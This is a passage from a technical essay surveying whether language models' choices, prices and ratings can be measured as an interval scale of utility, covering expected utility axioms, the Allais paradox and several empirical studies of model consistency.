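Separate variances for each outcome solve only part of the problem. A Thurstonian model could assign very little noise to the sums of money and a lot to the car. But the language model would probably also choose the car with a full tank over the same car with an empty one 99% of the time, which requires the car to have little noise too. If the noise terms are independent, these frequencies imply that the gap between the car and $1,000 is smaller than the value of a dollar or a tank of fuel, whichever is larger. Avoiding this requires the noise in similar options to be correlated, which the standard model doesn't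 allow.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same objection about human judgments of chatbot answers. Correcting an obvious spelling mistake and correcting dangerous medical advice might both win nearly 100% of comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat them as equally important. For more than 25,000 pairs of answers, they asked people how much they would pay to get the better one. A model trained on these prices predicted new prices with 56% less squared error than one trained on choices alone. The gap should have been small if choice frequencies already captured the strength of preference, though some advantage was likely because only the first model had trained on prices.

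In Buchanan and Foster's experiment, reliability seemed to follow utility. The average log-odds were 1.8 for portfolios that the fitted formula rated as equal, 4.2 when one portfolio had a higher return but also more risk, and 6.1 when one was better on both counts. However, the last group is also the easiest to judge, because it involves no trade-off between return and risk.

Pairs in which one portfolio is only slightly better on both counts would help to separate how easy the choice is from how strong the preference is. If the log-odds for these pairs were close to zero, they would reflect the difference in value. If they were nearly as high as for pairs with a large advantage, they would mostly reflect how obvious the answer was.

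## Do models treat gambles as an interval scale of utility requires?

A model may pick one option almost every time just because the comparison is easy, so choice frequencies can exaggerate how much better that option is. With gambles, a researcher only needs to know which of two options the model prefers, and can use the probabilities in the gambles to work out how far apart the outcomes are in utility. This works if the model's preferences obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for choices under risk.

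### The expected utility theorem

A gamble assigns a probability to each outcome on a list, and a sure outcome is a gamble that gives one outcome a probability of 1. We can mix two gambles by tossing a weighted coin to decide which one to play. The overall probabilities of the outcomes then form a new gamble.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves the theorem in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The theorem rests on four axioms. Two of them, *completeness* and *transitivity*, are the conditions for a ranking, which must now hold for gambles as well as outcomes. The other two are about mixtures of gambles. *Continuity* requires that if gamble L is better than M and M is better than N, then some mixture of L and N is better than M and some other mixture of them is worse than M. *Independence* requires that mixing each of L and M with the same third gamble, in the same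 proportion, does not change which is preferred.

The last axiom is unrelated to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns longer menus.

Continuity fails if an outcome is so bad that no chance of it is small enough to accept. For example, a model might prefer a parrot to a kayak but choose the kayak if the parrot came with any risk of an asteroid impact. A finite experiment can't establish this, because a model that turns down a risk of one in a million might accept one in a billion. *Revealed Rationality* notes that continuity conditions have no content for a finite collection of options.

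If all four axioms hold, there is a utility function u such that the chooser prefers L to M exactly when

Σ L(x) u(x) > Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) is the probability that L gives to outcome x. Each side is an *expected utility*, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. The theorem also states that any other function v with this property has the form v = ru + s, with r > 0. These are the permitted transformations of an interval scale.

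### Measuring one outcome with a gamble

The *standard gamble* finds the utility of a middling outcome by comparing it with a gamble between a better one and a worse one. For a pet parrot, the steps are:

1. Give the kayak a utility of 0 and the fall in global poverty a utility of 1.
2. Offer a choice between the parrot for sure and a gamble that gives the fall in poverty with probability p and the kayak otherwise.
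3. Raise p from 0 until the model switches to the gamble.

If the model switches at p = 0.3, the parrot is worth as much as the gamble, so its utility is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. If we had instead given the kayak a utility of 10 and the fall in poverty a utility of 60, the parrot's utility would be 0.3 × 60 + 0.7 × 10 = 25. In both cases the parrot lies 30% of the way from the kayak to the fall in poverty. We chose the utilities of those two outcomes freely, and the switching point then determined where the parrot lies between them.

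Independence lets us use this number in other gambles. The parrot is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the fall in poverty, so we can substitute that chance for the parrot in a coin toss between the parrot and the kayak. The coin toss is then as good as a 15% chance of the fall in poverty. We can reduce any gamble in this way to a single chance of the best outcome, and that chance is the gamble's expected utility.

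The earlier fits to choice frequencies also put the parrot at about 0.29 on this scale. A standard gamble result of 0.3 would support those fits, while a result of 0.6 would mean that at least one of the two methods mismeasures differences in value.

### The Allais choices

The economist Maurice Allais described choices in 1953 that many people find reasonable and that violate independence. Chambers and Echenique (2026), in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, discuss a version with four gambles:

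| Gamble | Prize | Chance of winning | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 80% | $0 |
| B | $3,000 | 100% | – |
| C | $4,000 | 20% | $0 |
| D | $3,000 | 25% | $0 |

When Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky offered these gambles in Israeli pounds, 80% of people preferred B to A and 65% preferred C to D. But C is a 25% chance of playing A, and D is a 25% chance of playing B; otherwise the player gets nothing. Under independence, anyone who prefers B to A must also prefer D to C.

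No utilities can reproduce both majority choices. If $0 has a utility of 0, preferring B to A requires u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000). Preferring C to D requires 0.2 u(4,000) > 0.25 u(3,000), and multiplying both sides by four gives 0.8 u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

If people make the Allais choices, the utility we measure with a standard gamble depends on which gamble we use. Chambers and Echenique reproduce these choices with prospect theory, in which people distort probabilities before weighing the prizes by them. With the parameters they use, $3,000 for sure is as good as a 94% chance of $4,000, so its utility is 0.94 on a scale where $0 is 0 and $4,000 is 1. But a 25% chance of $3,000 is only as good as a 19.8% chance of $4,000, which gives $3,000 a utility of 0.198/0.25, or 0.79.

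Random variation in answers can produce this pattern. The preference for C over D and B over A is called the *common ratio effect*, because both chances of winning shrink in the same ratio. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) cites a review in which 78% of 143 studies found evidence consistent with the effect, but explains that noise can produce it in someone who maximizes expected utility. For example, if a chooser's log-odds are proportional to the difference in expected utility and they pick B over A 80% of the time, they pick D over C only 59% of the time, because the difference between D and C is a quarter as large. The Allais combination of B and C then appears in 33% of trials, and the opposite combination, A and D, in 12%. This kind of noise still leaves D the more common choice, so it can't explain the 65% majority for C.

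### Utilities fitted to gambles

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues tested the expected utility property without standard gambles. They added gambles such as "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0" to the set of outcomes and estimated each gamble's utility, U(L), from forced choices, as for any other outcome. They then compared U(L) with the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the gamble's possible outcomes.

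In the earlier fit by hand, for example, the fall in poverty had a utility of 0.57 and the kayak −0.43, so a coin toss between them should have a utility of 0.07. If forced choices put the coin toss at 0.15, the error is 0.08. The average size of this error fell as models' scores on the MMLU exam rose, with a correlation of −0.87.

The trend was weaker (−0.68) for gambles with unstated probabilities. Mazeika and colleagues report that the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 was roughly the average of the utilities of individual candidates winning. Gambles like this also test whether the model's beliefs about the candidates' chances fit its choices.

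The experiment checks whether a scale derived from choice frequencies and an assumption about noise agrees with one derived from the averaging rule for gambles. If only the order of the fitted utilities were meaningful, there would be no reason for the utilities of gambles to follow the averaging rule. The smaller errors of more capable models are therefore some evidence that the distances between their utilities are also meaningful.

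But the errors were not negligible. They averaged roughly 0.3 to 1 on a utility scale from about −3 to 3, so even the best models were off by around 5% of the scale. An error of that size is compatible with Allais choices. In Chambers and Echenique's example, the distorted value of a chance at the best prize differs from its expected utility by at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.6 on a scale from −3 to 3. The test is also easy to pass when a gamble's outcomes have similar utilities. As long as a model places a coin toss somewhere between its two outcomes, the error can't exceed half the gap between them.

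*Revealed Rationality* summarizes this study as finding that larger models largely satisfy the expected utility axioms. The experiment tests a consequence of the axioms, but not the choices that independence directly compares. A researcher could test those choices by offering a model the common-ratio pairs above or Allais's other design, *common-consequence* pairs. In that design, both gambles share a component, such as an 89% chance of $1 million, and the researcher replaces it in both with an 89% chance of nothing. Token probabilities could make the common-ratio test stricter for models than it is for people, because if the noise is the same in both pairs, the log-odds of D over C should be a quarter of the log-odds of B over A.

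### Testing the four axioms one by one

*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested each axiom separately on several families of models, including Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3. The models could answer "A", "B" or "Indifferent".

| Axiom | Example | What counts as a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | $100 today or $105 tomorrow, in both orders | a refusal to compare, or an answer that changes with the order |
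| Transitivity | three moral options in pairs, such as telling a lie that saves a life | a cycle |
| Continuity | $20 for sure, or $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise, with p rising in steps of 5 points | more than one switch between the options |
| Independence | $30 or $20, then the same choice with a 33% chance of getting $10 instead | a reversed preference |

Models that reasoned in writing before answering violated the axioms less often. Tak and colleagues conclude that using non-reasoning models in economic settings is "fundamentally ungrounded". They chart the compliance rates for each axiom but don't give exact figures.

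The independence test is much easier than Allais's. In the example, one gamble gives $30 whenever the other gives $20, and both give $10 the rest of the time. Anyone who prefers more money to less will choose the first, including someone who makes the Allais choices. The prompts for continuity and independence also instruct the model to maximize its monetary gain. Failing these questions is a serious error, but passing them mostly shows that the model can follow that instruction.

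In the study's other gambles, which had no stated goal, many models' choices hardly depended on which option had the higher expected value when the models answered without reasoning. But Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure amount. Its fitted probability weights were also close to the true probabilities, so it didn't show the distortion that produces Allais choices in prospect theory. This is indirect evidence that reasoning helps with independence. But the main set of gambles only had chances of winning from 30% to 70%, and the Allais choices depend on a comparison with certainty.

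### Calculating the average

Newer models also tend to maximize the average prize. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models a choice between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. The sure amount at which a model switches from the gamble is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*. It was 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. The gamble pays 10 tokens on average, so a model that simply compares averages would choose it over 9 sure tokens but could accept 10. Its switching point would then be about 9.5, which matches the result for GPT-5.6.

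This is a standard gamble with a fixed probability and a varying sure amount. If GPT-4.1 maximizes expected utility, the utility of 7.57 tokens is halfway between the utilities of 0 and 20 tokens. But testing independence would require a second measurement with different odds, and every gamble in the study had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues point out that the method also can't distinguish risk aversion from a declining value of additional tokens.

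Buchanan and Foster's portfolio experiment offers some support for expected utility with a wider range of options. Their formula, V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), fits well on some portfolios. It is an expected utility because σ² + μ² is the average squared return, which makes V the average of x − βx² over the possible returns x. But the models saw only a mean and a standard deviation, not the separate outcomes that are mixed together in the independence axiom.

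Some studies take expected utility for granted. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) assumes that models maximize the expected utility of their profit on contracts, and derives each model's utility function u and its risk aversion, −u″/u′. This ratio is meaningful when u is measured on an interval scale. But if a model violates independence, another set of gambles could give a different u and risk aversion.

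A larger problem with relying on money and tokens is that a model that maximizes expected money obeys all four axioms, but its utility function is just the dollar amount in the prompt. Mikaelson and colleagues found that many of the newest models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, treated different scenarios as purely numerical problems and largely ignored what was at stake, including legal constraints. Claude Opus 5 was an exception because it was more averse to risk and more sensitive to the setting. Good results with money therefore don't establish an interval scale for parrots, kayaks and falls in poverty, where the prompt contains no number to average.

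Models can also be inconsistent about money. In the St. Petersburg game, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible ending adds $1 to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models for the most they would pay to play. At temperature 0.7, 26 of them gave a finite amount, with a median of $10.

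A finite bid is compatible with expected utility if each extra dollar is worth less than the last, as Daniel Bernoulli proposed. But when the researchers limited the game to 20 tosses, 26 of the 28 models bid its expected value, $21. So at least 11 models must have bid $10 or less for the full game and about $21 for the shortened one, even though the full game pays at least as much however the coin lands.

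If these bids reflect the models' choices, the models prefer a sure $15 to the full game and the shortened game to a sure $15. Transitivity then requires them to prefer the shortened game to the full game, even though it can never pay more. So they violate either transitivity or the preference for more money over less, and no increasing utility function fits both bids. The models probably calculated an average when it was finite and otherwise gave a number that sounded reasonable. Asking them to answer from a human perspective often lowered the bids but left most of these patterns in place. Huang and colleagues varied the prompts and compared models before and after instruction tuning, so their results don't show whether reasoning before answering would help.

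### How close do the choices have to be?

No real chooser obeys the axioms exactly. Helzner argues that classifying a chooser as rational or not discards the most useful information, which is how closely the choices follow the theory. He instead proposes measuring a sensitivity α, where the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(α × expected utility). At α = 0 the choices are random, and when α is large the chooser almost always takes the option with the highest expected utility.

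Helzner estimated α for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on insurance claims and on bets about urns. He varied the temperature and found a systematic effect on α in two of the four combinations of model and task. The study did not vary reasoning. A low α doesn't show which axiom was violated, because random errors and systematic violations can both reduce it.

His simulations suggest that an interval scale would be hard to estimate precisely. A realistic number of choices gave only vague estimates of the simulated chooser's utilities, even when the chooser followed the theory apart from noise. Including gambles with known probabilities makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but it narrowed the estimates by less than 1% when the total number of choices stayed the same.

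Chambers and Echenique give conditions under which small violations are harmless. Suppose we express the value of every gamble as an equivalent chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. In the example with the parrot, a coin toss between the parrot and the kayak should be worth a 15% chance. If the model treats it as worth 17%, the theory is off by 0.02. Let ε be a number larger than any such error, for any mixture of gambles. Chambers and Echenique prove that some expected utility function then lies within

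(k − 1)ε

of the model's actual valuation of a gamble with k possible outcomes, on a scale from 0 to 1. For two outcomes the bound is ε itself, however long the full list is. For a gamble over all 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, it is 499ε.

They also prove a version for independence. Suppose that whenever two gambles are equally good and we mix both with a third, changing one of the mixing probabilities by less than ε is enough to make the mixtures equally good. With n outcomes, the distance to an expected utility function is then less than n²ε. If ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.18 for three outcomes. For 500 outcomes it is 5,000, which is too large to be informative on a scale of length 1. These are worst-case bounds, so the true error may be far smaller.

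The approximate utilities are useful when the bound is small. If they are within δ of the model's valuations, they correctly order any two gambles whose expected utilities differ by more than 2δ. They are less reliable for fine comparisons, especially if the researcher measures them with small probabilities. In the prospect theory example, a utility of 0.94 for $3,000 implies that a 25% chance of $3,000 is worth as much as a 23.4% chance of $4,000, but the chooser values it the same as a 19.8% chance. The violation is less than four percentage points, but dividing by 0.25 to get the utility of $3,000 turns it into a difference of 0.15.

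The theorems still require complete, transitive and continuous preferences, and ε must be at least as large as the worst violation. The published results for language models don't show how large that violation is. Tak and colleagues counted how often models failed a test, and Mazeika and colleagues averaged the errors. A model could do well on both measures and still have very large violations on a few gambles.

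### Does independence have to be the axiom that fails?

The Allais choices are also consistent with independence if the outcomes are described differently. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) lets utility depend on what the other option would have paid. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $3,000 is then a different outcome from winning nothing when the other option was also unlikely to pay. But the utility of $0 then depends on the alternative, so one number per payoff isn't enough.

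Isaac Levi, whose theory allows for incomparable options, kept independence and gave up completeness. As Helzner explains, the chooser's utilities may be indeterminate. We can illustrate this with two utility functions, both of which give $0 a utility of 0 and $4,000 a utility of 1:

| Utility of $3,000 | A or B | C or D |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | B (0.9 against 0.8) | D (0.225 against 0.2) |
| 0.7 | A (0.8 against 0.7) | C (0.2 against 0.175) |

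Each function obeys independence, but the two functions rank the options in each pair differently. Someone who accepts both functions prefers neither option in either pair, and may choose on other grounds. They might choose B because it is safe, and C because the larger prize seems worth a slightly lower chance when both options will probably pay nothing. Since neither choice expresses a preference, the two choices can't violate independence.

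A forced choice can't distinguish Levi's explanation from a violation of independence. If models could also answer that neither option is better, they would give this answer for both pairs if Levi's explanation is right, but would firmly choose B and C if they truly violate independence. On Levi's account, the utility of $3,000 is a range from 0.7 to 0.9, and treating either choice as a preference would wrongly exclude part of that range.

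## Do stated prices and ratings agree with one another?

Instead of using gambles, a researcher can ask a model directly how far apart two outcomes are in value, for example how much more a parrot is worth than a kayak in money. These judgements produce an interval scale only if they are consistent with one another.

### Measuring differences

Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, worked out what this consistency requires. They start from two kinds of judgement: which of two options is better, and which of two differences is larger. Their eleven axioms include these conditions:

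- Both kinds of judgement are complete and transitive.
- The size of a difference doesn't depend on which of the two options comes first.
- If B lies between A and C, the difference between A and B is smaller than the difference between A and C.
- Adjacent differences add up, so two smaller steps in a row never cover more ground than two larger ones.
- Between any two options there is a third that lies halfway.
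- No difference is infinitely larger than another, so enough small steps will cover any large one.

If all the axioms hold, there is a utility function u that correctly ranks both the options and the differences between them. That is, |u(x) − u(y)| is at most |u(z) − u(w)| exactly when x and y differ no more than z and w do. As with expected utility, only the zero and the unit can be chosen freely, so the utilities form an interval scale.

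The proof works like measuring with a ruler. We give one option a utility of 0 and a better one a utility of 1, then repeatedly halve the gap between them. To find the utility of an option in between, we count how many of the equal steps fit below it. After ten halvings, the count gives the utility to within 1/1,024. A finite list of outcomes can't contain all these halfway points, so a researcher with a list of 500 can test only the proof's other conditions.

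If a chooser puts a number on each difference, there is a simpler check. Utility differences satisfy

u(C) − u(A) = [u(B) − u(A)] + [u(C) − u(B)],

so the number for the step from A to C must equal the numbers for A to B and B to C added together.

Suppes and Winet suggested comparing differences in utility by asking how much someone would pay to swap one thing for another. They assumed only that people would pay more for a larger difference. Suppose someone pays $1 to gain one unit of utility and $4 to gain two. The payments don't add up, because two one-unit gains cost $2 separately and $4 together, but the larger payment still goes with the larger difference. Payments that fail this addition check therefore can't be used as utility differences, although their order might still support an interval scale.

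### Two ways to ask for a price

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, applied the stricter check to six language models. Each prompt contained a short description of a user's preferences, such as "Keeping the fare low is my main priority". The model then answered one of two types of question about flights, apartments or hotel rooms:

- An *item question* asks for the most the user would pay for one item, without listing a price.
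- An *offer question* describes two items with their prices and asks how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent. A positive answer means that the second item could cost more.

The researchers assume that the utility of an offer is the value of the item minus its price. Economists call this *quasi-linear* utility, and it implies that a dollar is worth the same to the user whatever they buy. Each item can have any value at all. If item x costs p and item y costs q, the price change r that makes the offers equal satisfies U(y) − (q + r) = U(x) − p, which gives

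r = [U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

Suppose an eight-hour flight costs $250 and a five-hour flight costs $400. A model answers the item questions by estimating that the user would pay at most $300 for the slow flight and $480 for the fast one. The slow flight then leaves the user $50 better off and the fast one $80 better off, so the fast flight could cost $30 more and still be as good a deal. But the model's answer to the offer question is that the fast flight would have to be $20 cheaper to be as good as the slow one. The two results differ by $50, or 15% of the average price, and the item answers favor the fast flight while the offer answer favors the slow one. This comparison is one of two local tests in the study.

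The other local test uses only offer questions and checks whether the answers for intermediate steps add up to the answer for the direct comparison. Suppose there is also a six-and-a-half-hour flight for $320. The model answers that this flight could cost $10 more when compared with the slow one, and that the fast flight could cost $5 more when compared with this one. The steps add up to $15, but the model answered −$20 when it compared the fast flight directly with the slow one, so the gap is $35.

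The overall test finds the item values that best fit all the answers. In the example, the item questions give values of $300 and $480, a difference of $180, while the direct offer question implies a difference of $130. A least-squares fit to these three answers gives values of $316.67 and $463.33, with each answer off by $16.67. A $50 disagreement between two ways of asking can therefore occur even when the overall error is only about $17.

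Ford and colleagues asked each of 300 questions 15 times, each time in a new conversation. They used three descriptions of users for each type of item, which made nine groups of questions per model. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error of the best fit, averaged over the three descriptions, with the error as a percentage of the average listed price in brackets.

| Model | Hotels, per night | Apartments, per month | Flights |
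|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $109.2 (19.9%) | $38.3 (1.6%) | $16.9 (4.6%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $104.0 (18.9%) | $47.5 (2.0%) | $7.7 (2.1%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $105.7 (19.2%) | $51.7 (2.2%) | $14.6 (4.0%) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | $127.6 (23.2%) | $73.9 (3.2%) | $10.9 (3.0%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $198.0 (36.0%) | $142.3 (6.1%) | $18.1 (4.9%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | $247.2 (44.9%) | $65.3 (2.8%) | $18.4 (5.0%) |

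To test whether chance could explain these errors, the researchers simulated answers that varied as much as the real ones but came from a single set of values. For five of the models, chance couldn't explain the errors in any of the nine groups, but for Qwen it could explain them in five of the nine. Qwen's answers varied more, which makes a real inconsistency harder to prove. The result doesn't mean Qwen was more consistent, since its errors on flights and hotels were the largest of all.

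The hotel errors aren't directly comparable with the others. The flight fits had 19 item values to match 38 answers, while the hotel fits had only three to match 23. The hotel offers also included strange ones, such as a half-star room for $1,000.

The local tests show where the answers disagree:

| Model | Steps don't add up (of 96) | Item and offer questions disagree (of 48) | They favor opposite offers (of 48) |
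|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66 | 41 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51 | 37 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 37 | 40 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 38 | 31 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53 | 42 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 6 | 20 | 1 |

The last column counts only cases in which both preferences were too clear to be sampling error. Five of Claude's six such cases were among its 18 flight comparisons. If an assistant used these answers to book a flight, its choice would sometimes depend on which type of question it had asked.

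Dividing a change into more steps made the addition check harder to pass. The researchers took four gradual changes, such as a shorter travel time, and split each into two to sixteen steps. For GPT-OSS, the average gap between the direct answer and the sum of the steps grew from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen. One possible cause is a tendency to name a sizable amount for any improvement, however small. If a model never answered less than $10, its prices for sixteen small improvements would total at least $160, even if the whole improvement were worth $80. Such answers could still rank differences correctly, which is all that Suppes and Winet needed. The study tested the dollar amounts, not this weaker condition.

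The models were judging what a described user would pay, so these results don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent. A two-sentence description isn't enough to determine most dollar values, and a model may assume different missing details in each prompt. People guessing on behalf of a stranger might do the same, and the study has no human answers for comparison. But a report that a model itself would pay $200 for an outcome needs the same checks, because both types of question in this study asked for dollars and still didn't produce a single dollar scale.

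### Prices inferred from yes-or-no answers

Researchers can also infer a model's price from the offers it accepts, without asking for one. In *Cash or Comfort?*, Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025) had six models act as an assistant that decides whether a user should accept offers of €0.10 to €1,000 for waiting, walking, going hungry or feeling pain. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each model's answers and took the price to be the amount at which the curve crossed 50% acceptance.

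Prices for an hour's wait ranged from €0.20 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to €11.09 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For a shock at half the user's pain tolerance, Llama 3.3 70B accepted about €1 and GPT-4o about €149, while Mixtral 8x22B refused even €1,000. The estimates looked precise, but they applied only to the exact wording of the prompt. Llama's price for an hour's wait was €0.96 with almost no margin of error, yet it rose above €1,000 when the prompt was in Chinese.

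A 50% point is a price only if the model accepts larger offers and rejects smaller ones. Most answers followed this pattern, with two exceptions. Some models tended to reject round sums such as €10, €100 and €1,000, even though they accepted smaller amounts for the same inconvenience. In at least one scenario, every model rejected or undervalued money that came with no inconvenience, such as €1,000 for waiting zero minutes.

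When the researchers asked models to explain their refusals, they often replied that free money was suspicious. People also turn down free money because they suspect a catch. A model that refuses for this reason may be acting sensibly, but the researcher is then measuring the value of the wait together with an imagined catch. When the models reasoned in writing, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o stopped refusing free money in the waiting scenario, and three others refused it less often. If suspicion had caused the refusals, the models would now be pricing something closer to the outcome in the prompt.

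Newer models pass some of these basic tests. In *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026), models voted on a tax to pay for a public good in a watershed. Support from Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra fell clearly as the tax rose. When the tax was $3,000 a year for five years on an income of $75,000, Sonnet 5 never voted yes and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 first-round answers, even at that tax, so the most it would pay must be above $3,000 a year, if it has a limit.

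The study also tested whether models priced a larger good at least as high as a smaller one it contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o priced a whole region below its local watershed in five of eight comparisons. Sonnet 5 and Terra passed every such comparison.

Choices between two priced options can also yield a price. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a logit model to choices between hotel rooms. The price of a view is then its effect on the log-odds of choosing a room divided by the effect of one dollar. If a view raises the log-odds by 0.6 and each dollar lowers them by 0.03, the view is worth $20. The unit of utility cancels in this ratio, as it did in Buchanan and Foster's measure of risk aversion, so prices are easier to compare between models than raw utilities. The researchers found large differences between models,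 and the estimates also varied widely when they reworded the questions.

### People price one way and choose another

Ford and colleagues compared two kinds of pricing question but didn't compare prices with choices. Psychologists have made that comparison in people since the 1970s, usually with two bets. One offers a small chance of a large prize, and the other a large chance of a modest prize. Many people choose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern called *preference reversal*.

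In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) had 184 participants choose eight times between a long shot, which was a 25% chance of £50, and a safer bet, which was an 80% chance of £12. They also measured the price of each bet in two ways. Participants first chose repeatedly between the bet and various sure amounts, which let the researchers infer a price. They then stated a price by moving a slider.

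| | Inferred from choices | Stated directly |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the long shot | £6.55 | £18.32 |
| Average price of the safer bet | £8.18 | £8.87 |
| People who usually chose the safer bet but priced the long shot higher | 12 | 117 |
| People with the opposite reversal | 1 | 1 |

Eighty-five people priced the long shot at more than £12, yet all eight times chose the safer bet, which could never pay more than £12. Inconsistent choosing can't explain this, because the same people's choices were almost always transitive. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, had already traced most reversals to overpricing of long shots. They argued that people give more weight to the size of a prize when they answer with a sum of money.

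Each method was fairly consistent with itself. The rank correlation between people's stated prices for two different long shots was 0.92, but the correlation between their stated and inferred prices for the same long shot was only 0.17. A language model's stated prices could also disagree with the values inferred from its choices. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to GPT-4o's forced choices predict its other forced choices well, but this doesn't show that they would predict its stated prices.

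The reversal rates for people and models aren't comparable. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, 118 of 184 people reversed their preferences, while no model in the study by Ford and colleagues did so in more than six of 48 comparisons. But Loomes and Pogrebna used bets of a kind known to cause reversals, and the study of models used ordinary purchases (flights, apartments and rooms). A direct comparison would have models price the same two bets and then choose between them.

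### Ratings on a scale with two ends

Unlike a price, a rating has a maximum. If a model rates a pet parrot 7 out of 10 and a ten percent fall in global poverty 10, it can't rate a fifty percent fall any higher. To keep room at the top, a model that doesn't know which outcomes are coming next has to add fewer points for the same improvement as outcomes get better. It can add equal points for equal improvements only if it knows the range of outcomes in advance, and even then the format doesn't require it to.

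Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, show how much this matters. They asked models how winning or losing between £0.20 and £12 would feel, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). These were first-person ratings, so unlike the flight prices they concerned the model's own answers and not a user's. The researchers treat them as reports and not as evidence that a model feels anything. They fitted a curve of the form

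rating = β × amount^ρ,

with separate values for gains and losses. Here β is the size of the rating for £1. If ρ is 1, the curve is a straight line and doubling the amount doubles the rating. If ρ is 0.2, doubling the amount raises the rating by only 15%.

When nine chat models rated each amount in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, so even small sums often received ratings near the end of the scale. Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated the amounts in a setup that showed their earlier ratings and in another that put all the amounts in one prompt. A second experiment used percentage gains and losses on stocks.

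| What the model saw | ρ for sums of money | ρ for stock prices |
|---|---|---|
| One amount | 0.16–0.20 | 0.26–0.43 |
| One amount and its earlier ratings | 0.34–0.56 | 0.52–0.68 |
| All the amounts | 0.87–0.98 | 0.98–0.99 |

All of these curves rank the amounts in the same order, but they differ in the relative sizes of the steps between amounts. The step from £2 to £10 is eight times as large as the step from £1 to £2 on a straight line, but only about three times as large when ρ is 0.2. Changing the zero and unit cannot turn one curve into the other, so at most one of them can be an interval scale of how good the amounts are.

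The straight line isn't necessarily the right one, because a model that sees all the amounts can give the largest the top rating and scale the others in proportion. If the list went up to £1,000 instead of £12, the same method would give £12 a rating close to zero. The ratings would be comparable within each list but not between lists. For parrots and kayaks, the prompt contains no amounts to scale.

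The models also treated gains and losses differently when they rated outcomes separately. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about +50 but equally large losses at only about −26. This asymmetry largely disappeared when the models chose between gambles and sure amounts. A model's own ratings didn't reliably explain its choices better than the sums of money did. Marks and Vollberg point out that a choice always shows at least two outcomes, so the ratings and choices may differ because the models could compare outcomes when choosing, not because a separate set of values lies behind the ratings.

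The numbers on a scale can also change the answers. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in their number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. On average, changing one of these features moved a score by about 0.1, after all scores were converted to a range from 0 to 1, and put about 20% of texts in a different category (low, middle or high). Detailed scoring instructions made almost no difference.

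Rounding explains some of this, because a three-point scale has no whole number between the middle and the end. But on the 21-point scales, rounding to a whole number can move a score by at most 0.025, and switching between allowing only whole numbers and allowing any number moved scores by 0.078 on average. Toxicity scores changed the most. On scales with negative numbers, models seemed to treat 0, the midpoint, as "not toxic". People similarly choose the lower half of a scale less often when its numbers run from −5 to +5 instead of 0 to 10.

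These were scores for texts, not for outcomes that a model might prefer, and a shift in scores doesn't by itself prove that the steps on a scale are unequal. If a model treats 0 as "not toxic" on both scales, its scores on the −5 to +5 scale might be half its scores on the 0 to 10 scale, which would leave the relative sizes of the gaps between scores unchanged. To test for equal steps, a researcher has to check whether those relative sizes stay the same from one scale to the other. Suppose a model rates three outcomes 2, 5 and 8 on the 0 to 10 scale, but −4, 2 and 3 on the −5 to +5 scale. The gap between the first two outcomes is the same size as the gap between the last two on the first scale, but six times as large on the second.

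## When does "one life is worth ten" mean something?

An exchange rate between lives depends only on which outcomes a model values equally. If a model values ten lives in one country exactly as much as one life in another, the rate is ten to one. The "ten" is a count of people, not a ratio of utilities, so two rating scales that score the same outcomes as equally good give the same rate, even if they differ on how much better one outcome is than another.

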